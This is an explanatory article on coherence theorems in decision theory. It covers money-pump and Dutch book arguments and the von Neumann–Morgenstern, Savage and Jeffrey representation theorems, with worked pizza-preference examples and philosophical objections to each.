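# Coherence theorems in decision theory: what it means for preferences and beliefs to be viewable as consistent

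## What a coherence theorem says

Decision theory is the study of how agents, such as people or firms, choose and ought to choose, especially when they are unsure what will follow. A coherence theorem is a mathematical result that links some kind of inconsistency in an agent's preferences, beliefs or choices to a penalty. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proved many of these theorems since the 1920s, and they are one of the main reasons for describing rational choice in terms of probabilities and utilities.

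The usual first example, given here as it appears in Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Coherence theorems*, is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner starts with a slice of pineapple, pays a penny to switch to onion, and then accepts two free swaps, from onion to mushroom and from mushroom to pineapple. The diner ends up with the original slice and one penny less than if they had refused all three offers.

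Arbital generalises from this example to say that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be "viewable as consistent in way X, or else penalty Y happens". For the diner, X is having no cycle in their preferences, and Y is paying to end up back where they started.

The story doesn't settle which topping the diner ought to like. Three toppings can be strictly ranked from best to worst in six ways, and the diner would keep the penny with any of these rankings, as Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in a longer essay for the same site, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) made the same count in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, using timocracy, oligarchy and democracy instead of toppings. They held that formal conditions can rule out a pattern of preference as irrational but cannot yield any particular evaluation.

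The agent also only has to be *viewable* as consistent, which is a weaker condition than it may sound. In Yudkowsky's essay, a hospital administrator named Robert spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as he can. He funds every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between. An observer can describe Robert as pricing a life at $510,000 or, equally well, at $590,000. Robert himself may have no figure in mind and may find the idea of one repugnant.

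### Basic terms

The basic relation is "at least as preferred as". An agent *strictly prefers* A to B if A is at least as preferred as B and B is not at least as preferred as A, as with the diner who would pay to have onion instead of pineapple. The agent is *indifferent* if each is at least as preferred as the other, which is how most people feel about two identical slices of the same pie. (It may also happen that neither option is at least as preferred as the other. That is not indifference, and whether a rational agent can have such gaps is a live dispute.)

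A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a coin flip that brings a slice of onion pizza on heads and nothing on tails. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers, such as 3 for onion, 2 for pineapple and 1 for mushroom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the *expected utility* of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An even chance of onion or mushroom therefore has an expected utility of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. The numbers represent the agent's preferences and are not a further good that the agent wants. They describe the same behaviour if they are all multiplied by 9.2, as Yudkowsky's essay suggests.

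A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a number. For example, the philosopher Alan Hajek says his credence that a coin will land heads is ½, which corresponds to his valuing at 50 cents a bet that pays $1 if it does.

Finally, an option or strategy is *dominated* if an available alternative is at least as good in every respect that matters and better in at least one. Yudkowsky's example is a trader, Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had made no trades, she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges. Her strategy is therefore dominated, however much she likes oranges, provided apples are worth something to her. Her trades also fit no fixed rate of exchange, because the first makes sense only if an orange is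 worth at least 4 apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most 2.

### The four parts of a result

A full statement of a coherence theorem must specify what kind of thing can have property X, what X is, what Y is, and which assumptions lead from the lack of X to Y.

X may be a property of choices, of preferences, of credences, or of whole policies (a policy is a rule that fixes an act for every observation the agent might make). Arbital defines preference by behaviour: a diner "locally prefers" onion pizza to pineapple if, offered both, the diner takes onion. Davidson and colleagues were wary of equating preferences with choices, because choices are made one after another. A man who takes a over b, then b over c, then c over a may have had a consistent ranking at each moment and changed his mind in between. They found it more plausible to treat preferences as lasting dispositions,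 with choices as evidence for them. On that view, a record of circular choices is a reason to suspect a cycle of preferences, but further facts about the person could overturn that suspicion.

X must be specified each time, because "coherent" has no meaning by itself. Suppose the diner sorts out the toppings and now ranks onion first, pineapple second and mushroom last. The same diner might still have a credence of 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.7 that it will land tails. The preferences over toppings are free of cycles but the credences violate the rules of probability, so it would be useless to call this person simply "coherent" or "incoherent". Hajek reports that some writers include the penalty in the definition, calling credences "incoherent" if there is a *Dutch book* against the agent, that is, a set of bets at prices that guarantee a net loss. Under that definition, it is trivial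 that incoherent agents can be made to lose. The substantive claim is the theorem that credences which break the probability axioms are open to such a set of bets.

The penalty can vary while X stays the same. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) list three penalties for intransitive choice patterns, of which the pizza cycle is the simplest case. The first is the money pump, the scheme that cost the diner a penny. The second is that the pairwise preferences do not extend to a choice from the whole menu, because whichever of the three slices the diner picks, the diner likes another one better. The third is that whoever sets the agenda can influence the outcome. If the diner first chooses between pineapple and mushroom, and then between the winner and onion, the diner ends with onion. If the first choice is between onion and pineapple, and mushroom comes in afterwards, the diner ends with mushroom.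 A reader may find one of these penalties serious and another unimportant, so it matters which one a given theorem establishes.

The loss does not have to be money, either. In an example Arbital borrows from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, a traveller with circular preferences among three Californian cities wastes a lot of money on taxis. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, notes that an agent who does not care about money does nothing irrational in losing it. He therefore uses what he calls a *souring*, which is a version of an option that is certainly a little worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, such as the same slice slightly colder.

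The argument depends on its assumptions more than is obvious from the story. The diner must prefer onion to pineapple by enough to pay a penny for the switch, and these preferences must not change while the offers are being made. The diner must also judge each offer without considering the ones that follow. Gustafsson thinks the simple version of the pump fails because of this last assumption, since a diner who knows all three offers in advance can foresee the result of accepting them. He goes on to build versions that work against agents with foresight.

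The same four questions apply to results that look quite unlike one another.

| Result | X is a property of | X | Y | Some of the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza pump | Preferences between pairs of options | No cycles | Paying for something the agent could have kept for free | Stable preferences; each offer taken on its own merits |
| Alice's fruit | A series of trades | One set of exchange rates fits every trade | Less of some fruit and no more of any other | More of each fruit is better; trades come in small enough units |
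| Dutch book theorem | Credences | The probability axioms | A set of bets that loses whatever happens | Credences fix the prices at which the agent will bet |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Whole policies | The policy fits some starting probabilities, updated by Bayes's rule as evidence comes in | Another policy does at least as well in every possible world and better in some | Utilities fixed in advance; technical conditions on the available policies |

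### Penalty theorems and representation theorems

Every result in the table has the form "without X, Y follows". Writers also use the name "coherence theorem" for *representation theorems*, which have the form "given X, some mathematical structure Z describes the agent" and involve no loss.

We can prove a simple coherence theorem for the pizza case. Suppose a diner has a strict preference between every two of the three toppings, and there is no cycle. Then one topping must beat both of the others. (If every topping lost to some other, we could keep moving from each topping to one that beats it. With only three toppings, we would soon return to one we had already visited, which would be a cycle.) Give the winner the number 3, the better of the remaining two the number 2, and the last one the number 1. From any pair, the diner prefers the topping with the higher number, so a utility function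 represents these preferences. The proof doesn't rely on a waiter exploiting the diner for pennies.

The best-known representation theorem, by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, has the same form and concerns preferences over lotteries. As Elliott Thornley states it in the essay *There are no coherence theorems*, an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. An agent whose preferences violate any of these axioms therefore cannot be represented this way, but the theorem does not show whether such an agent loses anything.

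Cox's theorem, also on Arbital's list, is a related result. If the order in which two pieces of evidence arrive does not affect an agent's final beliefs, and some further conditions hold, then those beliefs can be translated into ordinary probabilities, even if the agent stores them as odds.

The two kinds of result can be combined. The contrapositive of a penalty theorem is "an agent that escapes Y has X", and a representation theorem then leads from X to Z. Establishing the popular claim that any agent which avoids dominated strategies can be viewed as an expected utility maximiser requires a representation theorem plus a penalty for violating *each* of its conditions. If even one condition has no penalty, an agent can violate it without penalty and the argument fails. Gustafsson's book tries to supply the whole set of penalties. He claims compelling money-pump arguments for completeness,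 transitivity and independence, and concedes that for continuity he has only something that is "almost" one.

### Theorems and the arguments that use them

A penalty theorem is a piece of mathematics. The claim that people *ought* to have property X is not, and it takes an argument to get there. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) sets out one such argument premise by premise. Its conclusion, probabilism, is that rational credences obey the probability axioms, and it has three premises:

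1. Ramsey's Thesis, which links an agent's credences to the bets the agent should accept.
2. The Dutch Book Theorem: if credences violate the axioms, there is a set of bets, each acceptable by the standard of the first premise, that together lose whatever happens.
3. The Domination Thesis: credences that require an agent to choose dominated options are irrational.

The argument is valid and the second premise is a theorem. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject Ramsey's Thesis, which is a claim about how belief bears on action, or the Domination Thesis, which is a claim about rationality. Neither is a mathematical claim. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, questions the link between belief and action. He observes that Dutch book arguments and arguments from representation theorems both reach their conclusion about belief by way of preferences,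 which do not obviously belong to the theory of what to believe.

The pizza story divides in the same way. Simple arithmetic shows that a certain sequence of swaps leaves the diner a penny poorer. It is a further claim that the diner's *preferences* are at fault, rather than short-sightedness or bad luck in meeting this particular waiter. Gustafsson partly addresses this in his definition of a money-pump argument, which must show that an otherwise rational agent would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, *even though it knew in advance what decision problem it faced*. This condition matters because losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality.

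### Origins

The betting argument came first. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched it in a 1926 essay published in 1931, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it independently in the 1930s. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their treatment of expected utility in 1944, and later that decade the statistician Abraham Wald proved his complete class theorems about policies for acting on data. The money pump dates from 1955, when Davidson and colleagues described a Mr. S., whose department head offers him a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the full professorship to the associate and the associate to the assistant for prestige, but the assistant to the full for salary. The department head charges him $25 for each move around this cycle. Davidson and colleagues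 credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Gustafsson doubts that they meant it as a proof that Mr. S. pays for what he could have had for free, since their main complaint was that his preferences leave him no rational choice among the three jobs. He traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 paper. Arbital and Yudkowsky's essay, which both apply the theorems to advanced AI, did much to spread the general phrase "coherence theorem" for all of these results. Thornley and his critics have since disputed which results deserve the name.

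## Preferences that can be represented by expected utility

The diner's utilities of 3 for onion pizza, 2 for pineapple and 1 for mushroom could just as well be 100, 2 and 1 when the diner is choosing between slices, because only their order matters. For gambles, the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter too. Suppose the waiter offers either a slice of pineapple or a covered dish that holds onion or mushroom with equal probability. The dish has an expected utility of 2 on the first scale, the same as the pineapple, but 50.5 on the second, where the pineapple is still worth 2. At most one of these scales can therefore represent the diner's preferences over gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences over gambles can be represented by expected utility, and how far those preferences determine the utilities.

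### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The notation X ≽ Y means that X is at least as preferred as Y, X ≻ Y means that X is strictly preferred to Y, and X ∼ Y means indifference between them. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise, where X and Z may themselves be lotteries. Only the overall probability of each outcome counts, so a 50% chance of a 50% chance of onion is the same lottery as a 25% chance of onion.

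The theorem has four axioms, which apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | "At least as preferred" carries over from one comparison to the next |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z | Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, does not change which is better |
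| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z | A small enough risk of Z does not make X worse than Y, and a small enough chance of X does not make Z better than Y |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms *if and only if* there is a function u, giving each outcome a real number, such that for all lotteries X and Y

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

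The expected utility of X, EU(X), is the sum of P(o) × u(o) over X's possible outcomes o, where P(o) is the probability of o. This version covers only lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, a restriction Gustafsson also adopts. He takes an outcome to be a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. If the diner cares whether the pizza is hot, hot onion pizza and cold onion pizza are two different outcomes.

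One direction of the theorem is easy to check. If a suitable u exists, the preferences are complete and transitive because any two numbers are comparable and "greater than or equal to" is transitive. Independence holds because the expected utility of pX + (1 − p)Z is p × EU(X) + (1 − p) × EU(Z), and replacing X with Y leaves the second term unchanged. Continuity holds because the expected utility of a mixture moves continuously from EU(Z) to EU(X) as p rises from 0 to 1, so it passes through EU(Y), which lies between them. Since each axiom is necessary, a single preferential gap rules out such a utility function.

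### Building the scale

The other direction is harder to prove because we have to construct u from the preferences alone. Let A be onion, B pineapple and C mushroom. We first assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, so u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

To find a utility for pineapple, consider dishes that hold onion with probability p and mushroom otherwise. The dish is better than pineapple when p is 1 and worse when p is 0. By independence, raising p always improves the dish, so the diner's preference switches at a single point, say 0.7. If the diner strictly preferred the dish at exactly 0.7, then by continuity they would still prefer it after a small extra chance of mushroom was mixed in, so the switch would have happened at a lower p. The same argument with a small extra chance of onion shows that the diner cannot strictly prefer pineapple. By completeness, the diner must then be indifferent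 between pineapple and a 70% chance of onion with mushroom otherwise, so u(B) = 0.7.

Suppose lottery L gives a 50% chance of onion and a 50% chance of mushroom, and lottery M gives an 80% chance of pineapple and a 20% chance of mushroom. The diner likes pineapple as much as a 70% chance of onion and a 30% chance of mushroom, so we can replace the pineapple in M with that lottery. (The independence axiom in the table covers strict preference, but the four axioms together imply the corresponding rule for indifference.) M then gives onion with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and mushroom with probability 0.44.

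Both lotteries now contain only onion and mushroom. They share a 50% chance of onion and a 44% chance of mushroom, and differ in the remaining 6%, which is onion in M and mushroom in L. Since the diner prefers onion to mushroom, independence implies that the altered M is better than L, and by transitivity the original M is better too. The formula gives the same ranking, since EU(M) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56 and EU(L) = 0.5.

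In the same way, the proof replaces each outcome of any lottery with an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes, then adds up the resulting chances of the best. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of onion in an equally good gamble between onion and mushroom. This explains why the theory uses a probability-weighted average and not some other formula.

If there is no best or worst outcome, any two outcomes with a strict preference between them can serve as the fixed points. Suppose the diner discovers truffle pizza and finds onion equally as good as a 50% chance of truffle and a 50% chance of mushroom. Since mushroom has a utility of 0 and onion has a utility of 1, truffle must have a utility of 2.

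### What the numbers mean

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we give onion 15 and mushroom 5 instead, pineapple must get 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12. Lottery M then has an expected utility of 10.6 and L has 10, so M still ranks higher. In general, if u represents the preferences, so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Mathematicians say that u is unique up to *positive affine transformation*. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ in their zero point and in the size of a degree.

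Other changes to the scale can alter the predicted choices even if they keep the outcomes in order. For example, squaring the original utilities gives 1, 0.49 and 0. The expected value of M is then about 0.39, below the 0.5 of L, so the squared scale wrongly predicts that the diner would choose L over M. All the correct scales have the same *ratio of differences* between outcomes. The step from pineapple up to onion is three-sevenths as large as the step from mushroom up to pineapple, whether the numbers are 1, 0.7 and 0 or 15, 12 and 5.

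These steps need not correspond to amounts of pleasure, because the proof used only choices between gambles. One diner may enjoy pineapple nearly as much as onion, while another enjoys it about halfway between onion and mushroom but dislikes taking chances. If both are indifferent between pineapple and the 70% dish, both have a utility of 0.7 for pineapple. The end points of each person's scale are also arbitrary, so a diner with a utility of 0 for mushroom may still enjoy it, and two people who each have a utility of 1 for onion need not like it equally.

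### Savage: probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities in a lottery as given. This works for a dish whose contents depend on a fair coin, but nobody gives the diner a probability that the kitchen will run out of onions. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that derives both the probabilities and the utilities.

Savage starts with *states*, which are ways the world might be, and *consequences*, which are what the agent ends up with. An *act* is any function from states to consequences. For example, ordering onion pizza might be the act that gets the agent an onion pizza if the kitchen has onions and a mushroom pizza if it does not. The agent has preferences over acts, and Savage's axioms for these preferences don't refer to probabilities.

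*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, a draft on the philosopher Edward Elliott's website, divides Savage's proof into three steps. The first defines "more likely" by which event the agent would rather have a prize depend on. If the diner prefers winning a free meal when the onions run out to winning the same meal when the oven breaks, the diner treats the onions running out as more likely. The second step shows that exactly one probability function matches this ranking of events. The third finds a utility function, again unique up to positive affine transformation, such that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility.

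The second step is surprising, because a ranking does not usually determine exact numbers. If one of two chefs is on duty and the diner thinks Anna is more likely than Ben, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 fit this ranking, and so do 0.9 and 0.1. A ranking with more comparisons can narrow the possibilities. If there are four chefs, Anna is as likely as the other three put together, and those three are equally likely, then Anna must have a probability of ½ and each of the others ⅙. Savage gets exact values in every case by requiring infinitely many states, which the agent can divide into ever less probable parts. For instance, ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences. By comparing the onion shortage with larger and larger sets of these sequences, the diner can place its probability to within about a tenth of a percentage point, and more tosses narrow it further. Similar theorems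 have since been proved for finitely many states under other conditions.

In his 1926 essay, Ramsey worked in the opposite order, first constructing a scale of utilities from preferences and then using it to measure degrees of belief.

One of Savage's axioms requires that replacing a consequence with a better one, in any state, never makes an act worse. This assumes that the ranking of consequences is the same in every state. Someone who prefers an umbrella to an ice cream in the rain, but the reverse in the sun, violates the axiom. We can avoid this by describing the consequences more fully, for example as "staying dry" and "cooling down".

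### Bolker and Jeffrey: preferences over propositions

Savage's framework also includes acts that nobody could perform. Any function from states to consequences counts as an act, so one act brings the diner onion pizza in every state, even those with no onions. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory without such acts, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for it. In this theory, the agent has preferences over *propositions*, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I order the onion pizza", and prefers one to another if it would rather learn that the first is true. Acts, states and consequences are all propositions, and the agent has a probability and a utility for each.

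The central rule of the theory is an averaging law. If X and Y cannot both be true, the utility of "X or Y" is the average of their utilities, weighted by how likely each is:

u(X or Y) = [P(X) × u(X) + P(Y) × u(Y)] ÷ [P(X) + P(Y)].

News that the dish contains either onion or pineapple is therefore no better than news that it contains onion, and no worse than news that it contains pineapple.

The representation is less unique than Savage's. Suppose a diner who hopes to eat outside thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, with utilities of −1 for rain and 1 for dry weather. The average utility is 0. It stays 0 if we change rain's probability to 0.25 and its utility to −2, and dry weather's probability to 0.75 and its utility to ⅔. Dry weather is also still the better news. We can extend this change to every proposition X by multiplying its probability P(X) by 1 + ½u(X) and dividing its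 utility u(X) by the same amount. The product P(X) × u(X) stays the same, so the averaging law still holds, and the new utilities rank all propositions in the same order as before. The preferences therefore don't determine whether the diner thinks rain as likely as dry weather. Such changes are impossible only if the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

### Choosing "as if"

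An agent that satisfies the axioms need not calculate with the utilities that represent it, just as Robert, the hospital administrator, need not have a price for a life in mind. It chooses *as if* it were weighing utilities by probabilities, but it might make those choices out of habit or by looking them up in a table. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the example of a cash machine, which we can represent as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic.

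Meacham and Weisberg also imagine that Sherlock Holmes satisfies the axioms and then takes a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain course of action would endanger her, yet he prefers the course that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, though they no longer describe his beliefs and desires. Perhaps no mind could really be in this condition, as Meacham and Weisberg acknowledge. But that objection relies on a claim about how belief, desire and preference are related, which the theorem doesn't include.

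How much this matters depends on what the theorem is used for. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes measuring an agent's beliefs and desires from justifying what decision theory claims about rational ones. Meacham and Weisberg think the theorems do neither. On justification, they give the example of Jones, who would maximise his expected utility by drinking the fine whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. If rationality requires only that his preferences be representable as those of *some* expected utility maximiser, Jones has done nothing wrong, because a puritan who maximises expected utility could do the same.

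We need a further premise to criticise Jones, which Meacham and Weisberg call Representation Accuracy. Under this premise, if an agent's preferences have such a representation, the probabilities and utilities in it are the agent's real degrees of belief and desire. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise finds nothing in the theorems to show that the constructed probabilities must match the agent's beliefs.

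Meacham and Weisberg argue that there is no empirical evidence for the premise, because real people don't satisfy the axioms. Many would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One could instead make the premise true by definition, but then everyone who has degrees of belief and utilities in the defined sense already maximises expected utility, and there is no point in advising them to do so.

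The remaining option is to claim only that people should choose *as if* they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this amounts to saying that people's preferences should satisfy the axioms, which was the assumption at the start. They are right as far as justification goes, but the as-if reading is still useful for prediction. If an observer learns that the diner satisfies the axioms, ranks onion above mushroom and has a utility of 0.7 for pineapple, the observer can work out the diner's preference between any two gambles on the three toppings.

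### Rival representations

An agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom can still be described in more than one way. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that we can replace the agent's probabilities with numbers that break the probability axioms and still get the same preferences, if we also change the rule that combines those numbers with utilities.

We can replace each probability p with 9p + 1. Impossible events then get 1, certain events get 10, and heads and tails get 5.5 each, for a total of 11, more than a certain event gets. To value a lottery, we then multiply each outcome's utility by its new number, subtract the utility, and add up the results. In lottery M, the 80% chance of pineapple becomes 8.2, which contributes 8.2 × 0.7 − 0.7 = 5.04, and mushroom contributes nothing. Lottery L comes to 5.5 × 1 − 1 = 4.5. These totals are nine times the expected utilities of 0.56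 and 0.5, and the same holds for every lottery, so the ranking stays the same. If both descriptions fit the diner's preferences, why conclude that the diner's degrees of belief obey the probability axioms?

This is also a problem for Christensen's proposal to replace Representation Accuracy with the norm that anyone more confident of one event than of another ought to prefer staking a desirable prize on the first. Together with Savage-style axioms, this norm was supposed to require probabilistic beliefs. But Meacham and Weisberg note that any numbers in the same order as the probabilities satisfy it equally well. Their example is 1/(1 − p) − 2, where p is the probability, which gives −1 for an impossible event, 0 for an even chance and 8 for a 90% chance.

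Zynda's own response was that only the features common to all the representations are real, which leaves little more than the ordering of events from less to more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much, because on Zynda's view it would make no sense to say that someone thinks one event *much* more likely than another. The sizes of the gaps in confidence seem to explain why people hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but need a little longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being one.

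A better reply is that p and 9p + 1 describe the same degrees of belief in different numerical formats, provided we adjust the combining rule to match. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, another draft on Elliott's website, develops this reply by comparing credence with length. A 2-metre plank and a 3-metre plank placed end to end measure 5 metres. If we instead recorded each length as a power of ten, the planks would measure 100 and 1,000, and the pair would measure 100,000. We would multiply the numbers instead of adding them, but the planks themselves would not change. Ratios of credence remain meaningful within the usual format, so this view keeps more than the ordering of credences.

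The reply does not work for every alternative. Suppose one person thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and cares equally about what happens in each. A second person gives rain a probability of only 0.25 but cares three times as much about what happens when it rains. For the second person, rain has a weight of 0.25 × 3 and dry weather 0.75 × 1, so both weights are 0.75. The two people therefore have the same preferences over all acts. No renumbering of the first person's utilities produces the second's, because the same consequence would need one number in rain and another in dry weather.

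The draft gives a second example from theories in which agents have a separate attitude to risk. Someone might have a credence of 0.25 in heads and 0.25 in tails but always give the better prize a weight equal to the square root of its credence. This person would give each side of the coin a weight of ½, just like someone with ordinary credences and no special attitude to risk. The draft describes such cases as different psychologies, which seems right.

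Zynda's objection therefore still holds in a narrower form. Savage's probabilities are unique only among representations that use expected utility and give each consequence the same value in every state. We need evidence beyond a person's preferences to know whether such a representation describes their actual beliefs. The objection doesn't affect the weaker claim that an agent can be *viewed* as maximising expected utility, because that claim requires only one suitable representation.

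### Why each axiom needs its own argument

None of these theorems shows that violating an axiom is harmful or irrational, so anyone who claims that it is needs a separate argument for each axiom.

*Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, an online essay, tries to show that violating a version of Jeffrey's theory carries penalties. We can restate its argument for the averaging law with pizza. Suppose the diner likes onion at least as much as pineapple, but likes a mystery slice that is either onion or pineapple more than both. The diner then pays a penny to swap an onion slice for the mystery slice. Whether it turns out to be onion or pineapple, the diner is worse off than if they had kept the onion slice and the penny.

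Even this essay assumes completeness rather than showing that an agent is penalized for lacking it. It represents the agent by a rule that must select at least one option from any set, on the grounds that the agent must choose. But an agent with a preferential gap can also pick something when it has to. The probabilities and utilities that the essay derives may also be infinitely small or large relative to one another, which continuity would rule out.

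## Cyclic preferences and the money pump

The diner's original, circular preferences over pizza toppings break the transitivity axiom. No utility function can represent them, because each topping would need a higher number than the next one in the cycle, and therefore a higher number than itself. Defenders of the axiom use the money pump to argue that such a cycle is irrational, not just impossible to represent with a utility function.

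People can have cyclic preferences for understandable reasons. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in each case they prefer the cup with less sugar to keep their intake down. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three because they like sweet coffee. A committed democrat who always sides with the majority can also have cyclic preferences. If a third of the voters rank three options in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

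### The premises

Let A be a slice of onion pizza, B a slice of pineapple and C a slice of mushroom. The diner prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. Let A− be a souring of A, such as the same onion slice with a penny less in the diner's pocket. The argument that this diner is irrational has six premises:

1. A strict preference survives some small cost. Since the diner prefers A to B, there is some A− that the diner also prefers to B.
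2. The diner knows all the offers in advance.
3. The diner's preferences stay fixed while the waiter makes the offers.
4. What is rational at a point of choice depends only on what the diner can still reach from that point. This is *decision-tree separability*.
5. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
6. If certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

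The rest of the argument is a set of offers that makes a diner with these preferences pay for the slice they started with.

Without the first premise, the diner could escape by refusing every trade that costs anything. Gustafsson defends the premise by arguing that anyone who really prefers A to B must prefer it by some margin. The online essay *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* objects that the margin might be smaller than any payment that exists. For agents who care only about things that come in indivisible units, Gustafsson suggests imposing a small *chance* of a loss instead. The essay rejects this too, because offering a lottery requires a physical method of producing the right probability, and there may be no such method for arbitrarily small chances. The objection would protect only agents whose preferences were that faint, not a diner who would give up a penny, or wait another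 ten seconds, to have onion instead of pineapple. Gustafsson's argument also requires only that the soured option be possible, so it doesn't matter whether any real waiter could supply it.

Several philosophers have objected to the third premise because people may change their minds. Gustafsson agrees that they may, but replies that a diner who has to give up the cycle to avoid paying has not shown that the cycle was rational. A contributor to the online discussion *a confusion about preference orderings* points out the related assumption that the options are things we can speak of trading for one another, and that earlier trades do not affect how much the agent wants the next one. Slices of pizza meet these conditions fairly well, but it is less clear that whole careers or life histories do.

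The fourth premise, separability, implies that past options are irrelevant to the current choice. If the diner holds a pineapple slice and the waiter offers A−, the diner should consider only which of the two they prefer, regardless of the free onion slice they had ten minutes ago.

### The standard pump and how to escape it

In Gustafsson's standard pump, the waiter offers to swap the diner's A for C, then C for B, then B for A−. The offers stop if the diner refuses one. A diner who treats every offer as the last accepts all three and ends up with A−, as in the pizza story.

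Looking over all the possible results and aiming for a good one does not help a diner who never asks whether they will keep to the plan. Economists call planning this way *naive* choice. A naive diner must first decide which results are worth aiming for, which is awkward because every slice is worse than some other slice. Gustafsson considers a rule that excludes an option only if some alternative beats both it and everything it beats. This rule excludes A−, because A beats both A− and B, the only option that A− beats. A, B and C all remain, so the naive diner may aim for B and accept the first two trades. When the third offer comes, A is no longer available and the diner prefers A− to B, so they trade again and lose the penny.

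A *sophisticated* diner instead uses *backward induction*, which means predicting what they would choose at the last offer, using that prediction to decide about the offer before it, and so on back to the start:

| Offer | If the diner accepts | If the diner refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: A− for B | A− | B | Accept |
| Second: B for C | B now, but A− after the third offer | C | Refuse |
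| First: C for A | C, because the diner will refuse the second offer | A | Accept |

The second row also assumes that the diner prefers C to A−, which is plausible since they prefer C to A. The diner makes one trade, pays nothing, and stops at mushroom, which they prefer to the slice they started with.

The philosopher Frederic Schick made the best-known version of this objection in 1986. According to Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Schick thought that an agent who foresees the later offers may refuse to trade at all. Backward induction gives a slightly different answer, since a diner who refuses the first offer passes up a mushroom slice they would rather have. Either way, the standard pump fails against an agent who meets the second premise and thinks ahead.

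### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, repaired the argument by reversing the order of the offers. The diner again starts with A. The waiter first offers A−, in effect asking for a penny to go away. If the diner refuses, the waiter offers B in exchange for A, and if the diner refuses that too, the waiter offers C. The waiter leaves as soon as the diner accepts an offer.

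At the third offer, the diner can have C or keep A. They prefer C, so they would accept.

At the second offer, the diner can accept B or refuse it. They know that if they refused, they would accept C later, so they are choosing between B and C. They prefer B, so they would accept it.

At the first offer, the diner can accept A− or refuse. If they refuse, they will go on to accept B, so they are in effect choosing between A− and B. They prefer A−, so they pay the penny.

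The diner now has the onion slice they came with and one penny less. They could have kept the slice for free by refusing three times. Foresight protected the diner from the standard pump, but here it leads them to pay, because they can see that they would not refuse three times. In Gustafsson's terms, the pump is *forcing* because the diner's preferences require the losing choice rather than merely permit it.

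The obvious reply is that the diner should refuse all three offers anyway. To do this, they would have to turn down mushroom at the last offer, when only mushroom and onion are left and they prefer mushroom. If decision-tree separability is true, they have no reason to do so. A *resolute* diner, who keeps to a plan even against their later preferences, does escape. Rabinowicz accepted this in an earlier paper, *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), but argued that rationality does not require resoluteness. (Whether rationality permits it matters even more for the independence axiom, and the discussion of that axiom takes it up.)

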